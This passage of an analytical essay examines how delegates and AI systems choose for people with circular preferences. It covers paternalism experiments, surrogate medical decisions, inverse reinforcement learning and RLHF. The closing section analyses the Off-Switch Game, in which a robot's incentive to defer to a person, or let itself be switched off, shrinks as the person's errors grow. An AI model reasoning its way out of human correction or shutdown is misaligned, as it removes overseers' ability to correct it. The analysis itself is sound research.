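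This is a serious reply to Sugden about health, but it assumes that lifetime well-being is Jane's main aim. In answering critics of his book, Sugden instead defends putting people's opportunities before their welfare, including parts of it such as health.

Le Grand's reply doesn't support the designer. He thinks that evidence of mistakes can justify correcting people's means, as Dworkin's weak paternalist does, but not replacing their ends, because experiments can't show that someone's values are wrong. A diner whose preferences among three toppings are cyclical hasn't obviously failed to reach some further end. If they have, say because they can't imagine how heavy a mushroom pizza will feel at midnight, Le Grand's government would base its choice on how diners feel at midnight rather than on the designer's own taste.

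Sugden's principle has another weakness, which concerns sellers who create the wants they serve. Thaler and Sunstein complain about a stand at O'Hare Airport in Chicago that lures travellers away from fruit and yoghurt with the smell of cinnamon buns. Sugden replies that the smell is only a nudge, and that one can object to it only by assuming that the travellers' true preference was for yoghurt. But one can also object that the stand uses the smell to change what people want, whereas the café owner would have sold crab to people who were coming anyway. That objection doesn't depend on any opinion about buns or yoghurt. If mutual advantage requires only a willing buyer at the moment of sale, both sellers satisfy it, and so would a designer who could make diners crave mushrooms.

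The principle also requires the buyer to be present. The diner has sent someone to fetch one pizza, so the diner can't turn down the wrong one before it is bought. Sugden shows that a society can serve inconsistent people without appointing anyone to settle their preferences for them, but he doesn't show what a delegate should do when the diner is absent.

### The same argument about humanity as a whole

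The Arbital article on coherent extrapolated volition contains a version of the designer's argument on a much larger scale. An imagined objector says that people want different things, and that even if programmers pick some way to combine those wishes, "you'll be the one saying how to combine it". The objector adds that someone else might think they should get the whole world for themselves. The objector concludes that the programmers are ultimately deciding what the AI will do, and that any claim to justice is sophistry.

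Yudkowsky replies that some decisions are still less like "being a jerk" than others. He supports this with a story about two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would hate an AI built with the other's figure, and neither wants to settle on a number in between. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence by the ordinary rules of probability. Similarly, people who disagree about the future might agree on a method for finding out what everyone would want. Yudkowsky adds that agreement is easier before anyone knows what the method will produce.

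The comparison is weaker for disputes that may have no correct answer. An electron has a mass, and the scientists trust the method because it should lead them to the right figure. If the diner's preferences really are cyclic, there may be no correct topping, so people need another reason to accept a method for choosing one, such as its fairness or the say it gives the diner. Agreeing on the method in advance is still useful because it stops a designer from picking one for its result.

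Yudkowsky recognizes that this protection could easily fail. He imagines ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at the future it plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would be tempted to override it, but if they refused to look, they might miss a real fault in the machine. One of his suggestions is to let a single person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Elsewhere in the article, he would give the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the outcome, based on what they would want if they knew more, but no power to correct its details. Both arrangements leave the designers some control, but much less than if they could write the outcome themselves.

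The hardest challenge to the reply comes from a comment beneath the article, which describes several people with different ideas of a fair rule. Alice would give every living person equal weight. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter sees no obvious choice among these rules. A dictator of the world who wanted to behave decently could share everything equally or leave things as they are, but people would have fair objections to either choice.

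The commenter is right that "be less of a jerk" doesn't determine a single rule, but Yudkowsky's answer to the objector requires only that some decisions are worse than others. A programmer who takes the whole world for themselves has done worse than one who adopts Alice's rule or Carol's, even if nobody can say which of those two rules is fairer. The objector has made the same mistake about designers that the designer made about the diner. Both conclude that the options can't be ranked at all because they can't be ranked completely.

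## People who choose for others: their rules and what they do

Someone who chooses for another person may follow their own preferences without claiming any right to do so, or even noticing. Economists have studied this by letting people choose for strangers, and medical researchers by asking relatives to guess what a patient would want. Most of these people seem to have meant well, but their choices and guesses leaned towards what they wanted for themselves.

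### Setting a stranger's menu

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, found that people often prevent others from making impatient choices, even when they could simply advise against them. In their main experiment, 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne acted as "choice architects". Each architect saw several menus of three options, and each option combined a payment that day with another six months later. One menu looked like this:

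| Option | Today | In six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €12 | €14 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 |

The architect decided which of the three options a later participant, the chooser, could have, and had to leave at least one. The decision didn't affect the architect's own pay. Architects who merely disapproved of an option could say so in a message or mark it with a warning. Removing an option couldn't spare the chooser temptation, because every chooser ranked all three without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one the architect had left.

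Architects removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 45 per cent of them consistently enforced some minimum level of patience, while 38 per cent never removed anything. They were 2.9 percentage points more likely to remove an option for each extra euro a person would lose by choosing it.

Ambuehl and colleagues tested whether architects removed options simply because they enjoyed using a new power. In some rounds, both payments came on the same day, and one was in a laboratory currency. Its value in euros varied between choosers and was known only to the chooser, so an architect had no grounds for calling the chooser's trade-off a bad one. Architects removed an option and called the removal helpful in 11.7 per cent of these rounds, compared with 26.0 per cent of the ordinary ones.

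When architects had removed an option, they said 65 per cent of the time that the smaller menu was better for the chooser. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." But about a quarter of the time they said it was worse, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to help. In a second measure, architects weighed the restriction against small changes in the chooser's pay. The results also suggested benevolence, but they were too noisy to be conclusive.

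Economists often justify this kind of protection by saying that immediate money tempts people into choices they regret. If that had been the architects' reason, they would have removed fewer options when all the payments came a week later. They expected the delay to make choosers more patient but still removed impatient options at least as often, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

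But the architects did give some weight to the choosers' own views. In some rounds, they knew whether the chooser claimed to be patient or impatient and was happy about it. On average, they let an impatient person who was happy that way take €0.31 more on the day than an impatient person who often regretted their decisions.

### Projecting mistakes and projecting ideals

An architect who knows little about the chooser may treat their own preferences or ideals as a guide to what the chooser wants or should have. This is called projection. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish between projecting one's mistakes and projecting one's ideals. For example, a heavy drinker who wishes they could stop projects their mistakes if they support a tax on alcohol because they assume that other drinkers have the same problem. Someone who hardly drinks projects their ideals if they support the tax because they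 see little value in drinking and assume that others would lose little by giving it up.

The model behind the distinction uses three quantities, with higher numbers for more patience:

- *c* is what a person would choose if free to do so.
- *u* is what would be best for that person, in the architect's opinion.
- *m* = *u* − *c* is the person's mistake.

An architect who projects mistakes guesses a stranger's *m* from their own, and one who projects ideals guesses the stranger's *u* from their own. People who choose patiently for themselves probably have a high ideal of patience and make small mistakes. If architects project mistakes, patient ones can be expected to impose less patience on others than impatient ones do, because they assume others need little help. If architects project ideals, patient ones can be expected to impose more. An architect who relied on accurate knowledge of people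 in general would impose the same amount of patience regardless of their own habits.

Ambuehl and colleagues measured the architects' patience online, three to six days before the laboratory session. The architects chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, such as €8 on the day of the experiment or €10 some months later. The amounts and delays differed from those in the choosers' menus, so the architects could not easily copy their own answers.

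The results fit the idea that architects project their own ideals onto choosers. Among the 179 architects who removed at least one option and answered the patience questions consistently, the most patient let choosers take about €1.04 less on the day than the least patient (standard error €0.27). The largest possible difference was €5.

In a later task, the architect had to pick a single option for the chooser. The gap between the most and least patient architects grew to €1.59, or €1.66 when the calculation included those who had never removed anything from the menus. One architect who left the menus alone had written, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." When they had to choose for someone else, these architects relied on their own ideals as much as the others did.

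Part of the explanation is that people overestimate how many others are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient architects expected. Patient architects therefore restricted more people than they realised. Among architects who removed options, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many choosers their limits would affect, compared with 9.0 per cent of the least patient quarter. Telling architects how people had chosen reduced neither the false consensus nor the projection.

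Opinions about real policies followed the same pattern. Ambuehl and colleagues asked 403 people in Germany, including the 303 architects, about taxes in Switzerland that they were unlikely to pay themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, smokers' support for a higher tobacco tax was 0.88 points lower than non-smokers'. Frequent binge drinkers were also less supportive of a higher alcohol tax. If people mainly projected their own mistakes onto others, smokers and binge drinkers should have supported these taxes more than other people did.

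These are correlations, since the researchers didn't change anyone's patience or drinking. They also don't show why a patient architect imposes patience. Ambuehl and colleagues define people as projecting their ideals if they either believe others share their values or think others ought to. The first belief is a factual error that better information about the particular person should correct, but people with the second would keep imposing their preferences even if they knew exactly what the other person wanted.

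### When the decider knows what the other person wants

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) told people what another person would prefer. In his second experiment, 600 deciders could either let a chooser pick between a sure €15 and a lottery or impose one of the two. The lottery had an 80 per cent chance of paying €20 and otherwise paid nothing.

The deciders first dealt with a chooser who didn't know the odds, and they had to guess the chooser's preference. Of the 600, 132 imposed an option. Those who preferred the sure money themselves were about 26 percentage points more likely to impose it than those who preferred the lottery, even after Grossmann allowed for their beliefs about what most people would choose.

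Later the deciders dealt with another chooser who didn't know the odds. He had said what he would choose at several possible odds, and they learned which option he would have wanted had he known the real ones. Of the 188 people who imposed an option this time, many gave him the other one, which they would not have done if they had cared only about what he wanted.

The chooser's preference for the sure money raised the chance that a decider would impose it by about 25 percentage points, and the decider's own preference for it raised the chance by about 13. Only the first effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the two effects aren't statistically distinguishable from each other (p = 0.21). Grossmann writes that deciders used their own preference "to a similar extent", but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

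Some of the choices reflected neither person's preference. When decider and chooser both preferred the sure money, the decider imposed it in 43 of 54 cases (79.6 per cent). When both preferred the lottery, the decider imposed it in 12 of 23 cases (52.2 per cent). In the other 11, the decider imposed the sure money despite preferring the lottery and knowing that the chooser did too.

Grossmann suggests that some options seem more correct to impose, regardless of anyone's preferences. People may fear feeling guilty if they pick a lottery that leaves someone else with nothing, and this lottery was worth only €1 more on average than the sure payment. He found the pattern in an exploratory analysis of a small number of cases, so it needs to be replicated, but it is a reason not to read every safe choice as projection. Someone who chooses the safe option for another person may be trying to avoid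 blame, and may privately prefer the riskier one.

Grossmann also estimated how much weight people give to their own preference. In his model, a decider values an option *z* at

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z),

where U(z) is 1 if the decider prefers *z* and 0 if not, V(z) is the same for the chooser, and φ is the weight on the decider's own preference. He estimated φ at about one-third. Apart from random error, a decider with that weight would follow the chooser's preference whenever they knew it, because two-thirds outweighs one-third. When they have to guess, V(z) becomes the probability that the chooser prefers *z*. The decider would then impose an option they didn't like themselves only if they were more than 75 per cent sure that the chooser preferred it.

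### Rules for relatives and guardians

Unlike the participants in these experiments, relatives who make decisions for a patient usually have instructions about whose preferences to follow. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explain that if a patient can't decide and hasn't named a surrogate decision maker, most American states direct doctors to one chosen from a standard list of relationships. The surrogate must use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. If a comatose patient needs dialysis, for example, the surrogate should try to judge whether the patient would have accepted it.

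Another common standard is best interests. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the arguments, describes it as choosing the option that best promotes the patient's overall well-being. The patient's preferences remain important under this standard, but the surrogate can depart from them if another option would do the patient more good.

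Disability law offers a third standard. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said in its General Comment No. 1 (2014) that when nobody can determine an adult's wishes even after significant efforts, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace a judgement of best interests. A delegate following this rule would choose the option that best fits what the person has said, done and cared about.

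None of these standards allows a delegate to serve green peppers because the delegate likes them, but they differ in how well they work when the diner's preferences form a cycle. Substituted judgement works well if the menu is fixed, because the delegate only has to predict what the diner would choose, and the diner needn't have a ranking. The diner described earlier would choose onions if the kitchen had only onions and pineapple left, but pineapple if it also had mushrooms. The standard gives no clear answer when the delegate also controls which toppings the diner would compare.

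To follow the best interests rule, a delegate needs some measure of how good each slice would be for the diner. Without one, the delegate may fall back on their own idea of a good pizza. Under the best interpretation rule, the delegate can use wider evidence, such as a remark that the diner always wants something juicy after a run, but several interpretations may fit the diner's history equally well.

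Substituted judgement is appealing because it lets patients keep some control over their treatment when they can no longer speak for themselves. That control depends on surrogates knowing what the patient would have chosen. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) argue in *Substituted Judgment* that the evidence undermines the standard's moral basis.

### How accurately relatives predict

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler had collected much of that evidence in an earlier review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), which covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want various treatments in hypothetical situations, and each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. One question was whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped while they were in a coma after a major stroke, unable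 to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. The surrogates were right for 68 per cent of the 19,526 pairs of answers.

A figure like this can overstate how well surrogates know the patient, because two people often agree just by giving a popular answer. Another study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows how large the effect can be. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Of 200 patients, 97.5 per cent wanted the drug, and 97.5 per cent of surrogates predicted that their patient would.

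If someone had shuffled the surrogates and assigned them to patients at random, they would still have agreed in about 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1 per cent of cases. The real pairs agreed in 96 per cent. A statistic called kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement:

kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than in the shuffled pairs. In another of the four scenarios, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. Across all four, the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5 per cent of the time, but that figure includes matches expected by chance because some answers were popular.

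In their 2007 article, Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. It uses no information about the patient's character, religion or past, but in scenarios where the researchers could apply it, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates, who knew the patient personally. These scenarios were probably easier than average, and some gave no numerical odds, so the researchers had to judge whether the description sounded hopeful.

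The 2006 review found that discussing treatment in advance didn't make surrogates more accurate, and neither did having the patient choose the surrogate. Some individual studies found otherwise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) describes evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A surrogate who has talked to the patient may therefore feel more certain without being right more often.

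### Why relatives get it wrong

One reason is projection, in which surrogates' own preferences influence their predictions of what the patient would want. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) reports two studies of this effect. The surrogates' preferences explained more of the variation in their decisions than the patients' preferences did.

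In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007), people also tended to attribute their own preferences to their husband or wife, whether or not the couple had discussed end-of-life treatment and whether or not the spouse had formally appointed them to decide. They misreported what their spouse wanted 13 per cent of the time in a scenario with cognitive impairment and 26 per cent in one with physical pain.

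Projection can be more accurate than chance because people often want the same things. Suppose 80 per cent of people would accept a certain treatment. Surrogates who know nothing else about the patient and predict their own choice will be right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. (That this equals the average in the 2006 review is a coincidence.) Surrogates who instead use a survey to find the majority's choice, and always predict it, will be right 80 per cent of the time.

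However, the average doesn't show which patients bear the errors. The majority rule is wrong for all of the 20 per cent who would refuse the treatment, whereas surrogates who project their own preferences will choose correctly for one in five of them. Projection also works better within families than this example suggests, because relatives resemble each other more than strangers do.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some of their inaccuracy comes from being more or less willing to take risks than their partner, even when they understand what the partner hopes for. For example, two people can agree that life on a ventilator would be dreadful but disagree about whether a small chance of recovery is worth risking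 that.

Other surrogates aren't trying to follow the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A surrogate in a real hospital may therefore depart from the patient's wishes on purpose, out of concern for the patient, which makes the surrogate's own idea of a good life even more important. This doesn't explain the errors in studies that asked surrogates only for a prediction.

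### Software that predicts patients' wishes

If a simple rule can predict patients' wishes as well as relatives can, a better rule might predict them more accurately. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a database that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. For example, if 90 per cent of highly educated 70-year-old Native American men with severe Alzheimer's disease would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia, doctors would have strong evidence that a patient from that group would too. Under more recent proposals, AI would predict a patient's wishes from their own writing and records.

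*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) argues that AI may be more reliable than surrogates, but acknowledges that research has not yet shown whether AI's predictions are as good as theirs or worse. It also claims that surrogates do no better than chance. This is nearly true for some of the stroke scenarios, but we can't establish it from the surrogates' average accuracy of 68 per cent unless we know how common each answer was.

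AI might not do better just because it had read a lot of the patient's writing. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) points out that a system can imitate how someone writes without predicting which treatment they would choose. The prediction should improve if the person's messages include something relevant, such as religious views about medicine or earlier comments on treatment, but a large number of messages on unrelated subjects wouldn't help much.

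Even an accurate prediction of a patient's preferences supports only hypothetical consent, not actual consent. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) distinguishes a statistical reconstruction of what someone probably wants from a preference they have thought about and deliberately authorised others to use.

Relatives may not follow a prediction of what the patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of software that predicts a patient's preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme of the interviews was that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made.

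### When there is no single wish to predict

Most of these studies concern people who had a definite wish that the delegate didn't know or didn't follow. For example, a patient either wanted resuscitation or didn't, so researchers could mark the surrogate's answer right or wrong. Some patients change their minds, about 30 per cent of them unpredictably according to a review that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites, but changing preferences over time is different from having circular ones. None of the experiments asked people to choose for someone whose preferences were known to be circular, so they can't show how often delegates would take circular preferences as permission to follow their own.

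Grossmann applied his formula to two options, but it extends easily to the pizza diner. Suppose the delegate regards onions, pineapple and mushrooms as equally good for the diner, so that V is 1 for each, and sets V at 0 for green peppers. A delegate whose favourite is green peppers then values them at φ and the other toppings at 1 − φ, and would serve green peppers only if φ were above one-half. Grossmann estimates φ at one-third, so the formula suggests that this delegate would serve one of the other toppings.

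Suppose the delegate's favourite is mushrooms. Mushrooms are worth φ + (1 − φ) = 1, while onions and pineapple are worth 1 − φ, so the delegate serves mushrooms whenever φ is above zero. A delegate who gives their own taste a weight of 1 per cent would almost always defer to a person with clear wishes, but would serve this diner mushrooms every time.

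## How a designer's preferences enter an AI that serves an inconsistent person

By the formula in the last section, a delegate with even a slight taste for mushrooms would serve them to the pizza diner every time. An AI can do the same without enjoying mushrooms, because its designer decides how it interprets people's choices, what its training starts from and when it stops to ask, and each of these decisions can favour one slice over another. People who choose for others often project their own preferences onto them, but a designer can build in a preference without thinking about the diner.

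### Inferring what the diner wants

One way to build a delegate is to have it infer what people want from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and estimates a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Designers usually assume that people choose the best option available, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, concluded that a program could infer almost nothing without such an assumption.

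They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. The program can observe only the behaviour. Suppose the diner always takes mushrooms over green peppers. Three very different people would do that:

| Reading | What the diner wants | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Mushrooms more than green peppers | Takes what they want most |
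| Anti-rational | Green peppers more than mushrooms | Takes what they want least |
| Indifferent | Neither more than the other | Takes mushrooms whatever they want |

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the program knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the diner for longer wouldn't help. They also prove more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the observed behaviour. A designer who loves green peppers can therefore insist that the diner loves them too but makes a mistake at every meal, and nothing the diner chose could prove the designer wrong.

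The rational reading even fits a preference cycle. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do in each situation, and 0 for anything else. Onions are then worth 1 when pineapple is the alternative and 0 when mushrooms are. This reward makes the diner perfectly rational, but it only restates the diner's choices, so it gives a delegate no further help in choosing a slice.

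Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three readings in the table are among the simplest, because a program that reproduces the diner's behaviour needs only a few more steps to produce any of them. A sensible account needs much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing a sensible account, so that the person wants the opposite and errs in the opposite way, makes it hardly any longer.

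The argument about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which their preferred account was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal arguments that the sensible account is long. But their proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour does not rely on either assumption.

A designer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can reflect the person who makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite one in which people disagreed about which of some gambles it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

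However, a normative assumption need not reflect the designer's own tastes. Designers who love green peppers and designers who hate them can both accept that people usually choose what they like, which is enough to reject the idea that a diner who avoids green peppers secretly loves them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so people must share many such assumptions.

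Shared assumptions help less inside the cycle, because a designer who believes that the diner has a consistent ranking and sometimes makes mistakes must still decide which choice was the mistake. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an undated article about controlling AI, retells a story about Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the only other choice is blueberry. When the waitress returns to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. The pizza diner likewise chooses onions over pineapple, but switches to pineapple when mushrooms are also available.

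Many people would call this a mistake, and a designer might add a rule that extra options shouldn't affect a choice. A designer who adds that rule has decided that at least one of the diner's choices was wrong. The diner might not agree, because an extra option can be a good reason to choose differently. The article describes a guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If someone brought out an even larger piece, the guest could reasonably switch to the one they had just passed over.

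The article suggests counting something as a bias only if the person agrees that it is one. It acknowledges that an AI could influence the answer by its choice of questions. A similar problem arises when people say one thing and do another. A program designed to learn their true preferences could conclude that either their words or their actions reflect those preferences, depending on its model of human rationality.

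Evidence about how a person thinks might help show what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, infer from his confidence that his hand is better, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Anyone who could follow her reasoning step by step could tell which. But to do this with a real brain, they would first have to know what its parts represent. A delegate that tried to measure the diner's enjoyment in their brain chemistry, as Yudkowsky suggests, would face a similar problem.

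### Training on a preference cycle

Developers often train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer requests, collect pairs of its answers, and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They use these judgements to fit a reward model, which scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

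The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score. Two options with equal scores each win half the time. A wins 90 per cent of the time when its score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

Like a utility function, a set of scores can't reproduce a cycle of preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that, without ties, scores can match majority preferences only when those preferences contain no cycle. Their paper concerns groups and assumes that each individual is consistent. They write that cycles within individuals would make it "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group".

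Developers can fit a reward model to a person even if that person's preferences are circular. No set of scores can match all of those preferences, so the fitting procedure returns the scores that come closest.

The pizza diner example illustrates those scores. The formulas below are published, but the numbers are made up for this example. Suppose the diner chooses onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions, each 90 per cent of the time. The diner also chooses each of these toppings over green peppers 90 per cent of the time, and the developers ask about every pair equally often.

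Onions, pineapple and mushrooms have identical records, so they get the same score, which we can call 0. Green peppers get −ln 9. The best-fitting scores must predict the right total number of wins for each topping, and these do:

- **Each topping in the cycle:** it wins 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.9 of its three contests on average, and the model predicts 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.9.
- **Green peppers:** they win 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, as the model predicts.

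The reward model correctly predicts the diner's choices involving green peppers but misses the cycle among the other three toppings. It predicts that the diner will take onions over pineapple half the time, but the true figure is 90 per cent. It would give the same scores to someone who chose between any two of those three by tossing a coin. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), this kind of fitting ranks options as a Borda count would. When the developers ask about every pair equally often, this ranks them by their average share of wins, which is 63 per cent for each topping in the cycle and 10 per cent for green peppers.

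The language model's starting point matters in the next stage. Training that aims only for high scores can exploit errors in the reward model, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Xiao and colleagues write the goal as maximising

average score − β × divergence from the starting model,

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula that links the scores to the trained model's probabilities. Rearranged, it means that each option ends up with a probability proportional to

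starting probability × exp(score/β).

Suppose the starting model suggests green peppers 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three toppings 10 per cent. At β = 1, training divides the weight on green peppers by 9, from 0.7 to about 0.078. The other toppings keep a combined weight of 0.3, so green peppers end up with 0.078/0.378, or 21 per cent. The table also includes a starting model that suggests mushrooms 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

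| β | Green peppers, from a start of 70% | Mushrooms, from a start of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 75% |
| 1 | 21% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 78% |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0% | Approaching 78% |

If the penalty is weak enough, the diner's choices almost eliminate green peppers. The share of mushrooms rises slightly as green peppers disappear, because the three toppings in the cycle have equal scores and training keeps them in their original ratio of seven to one to one. So the diner's choices can remove a favourite that the diner ranks last, but not one inside the cycle.

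Real scores would rarely be exactly equal, and a weak penalty magnifies small differences. Xiao and colleagues imagine that 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to another. That answer gets a slightly higher score, and with no penalty the trained model would give it every time. In the pizza example, that lead is worth about 0.04 points. If onions had it, mushrooms, the starting model's favourite, would still get 74 per cent at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, onions would get 87 per cent, even though their lead might be an accident in the data.

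The designer may never have decided that mushrooms should come first. A starting model gets its leanings from the text it learned from and the example answers developers chose for its early training. Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty can pass on these leanings even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also cite 2023 research in which language models, now old, often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99 per cent. The diner's meal then depends on a leaning that the diner didn't supply.

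### Which questions, and whose answers

As with the swaps method, the choice of questions can favour a topping. Leaving green peppers aside, suppose the developers ask about mushrooms and onions half as often as about each of the other two pairs. The diner answers as before, but the best-fitting scores become about 0.41 for onions, 0 for pineapple and −0.41 for mushrooms. If the starting model treats the three equally, training at β = 0.5 gives onions 61 per cent, pineapple 27 per cent and mushrooms 12 per cent. Onions become the favourite because the developers ask less often about the one comparison that onions lose.

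In these examples, the comparisons come from the diner, but developers usually collect them from many other people, whose tastes may be quite different. Suppose those people preferred green peppers to each of the other toppings 90 per cent of the time, and the starting model suggested green peppers only 10 per cent of the time and the others equally often. Training would raise the share of green peppers to 50 per cent at β = 1 and 90 per cent at β = 0.5. The diner's dislike of green peppers would have no effect, because the training data would include none of the diner's comparisons.

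A group's preferences can also be circular when each member's are consistent, as can happen in elections. With three options, Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings lead to a circular majority. Under their assumptions about how rankings vary, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. A diner with a clear favourite could therefore get an assistant trained on a crowd's circular preferences, and the slice the diner gets could depend on the starting model.

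Developers don't have to reduce preferences to a single score, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that even methods that rate answers on several qualities usually combine the ratings into one number, which rules out cycles. Some methods compare each pair of answers directly and can represent a cycle, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

Liu and colleagues study another approach, in which two models compete, each trying to give an answer that people prefer to the other's. If either model always suggested onions to this diner, the other could win by suggesting mushrooms. With the diner's 90 per cent preferences and no penalty, both models would end up choosing at random, with equal chances, among the three toppings in the cycle and would never suggest green peppers. In practice, developers include a penalty here too, so the starting model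 could still have some influence.

Xiao and colleagues instead replace the usual penalty with one that makes the result depend only on the scores. In the pizza example, each topping in the cycle would be served 32 per cent of the time and green peppers 4 per cent, whatever the starting model. In tests on two small language models, this reduced a measure of the mismatch between the models' answers and the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 per cent. Designers can therefore limit the starting model's influence, though the diner would still occasionally get green peppers.

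### When an assistant gains by not asking

An assistant could avoid the problem by asking the diner, but its design may give it little reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to benefit a person but isn't sure what the person wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always makes the right decision, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does better whenever the action might help but might also harm.

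The gain shrinks when the person makes mistakes. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +1 to the person and is otherwise worth −1, while doing nothing is worth 0. The person judges correctly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. The expected values are:

- **Acting immediately:** 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- **Deferring:** 0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4.

Deferring is better only if the person is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Deferring is worth 0.5 with a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.1 with a person who is right half the time. The threshold rises with the robot's confidence. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, the person must be right more than 90 per cent of the time for deferring to be better.

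Limiting a person's control over an AI is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. Their model of human error is more realistic than a fixed error rate, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance a designer has to strike between a robot that is too sure what an irrational person wants, and so has less reason to let them switch it off, and one that is so unsure that it defers too much to be of much use.

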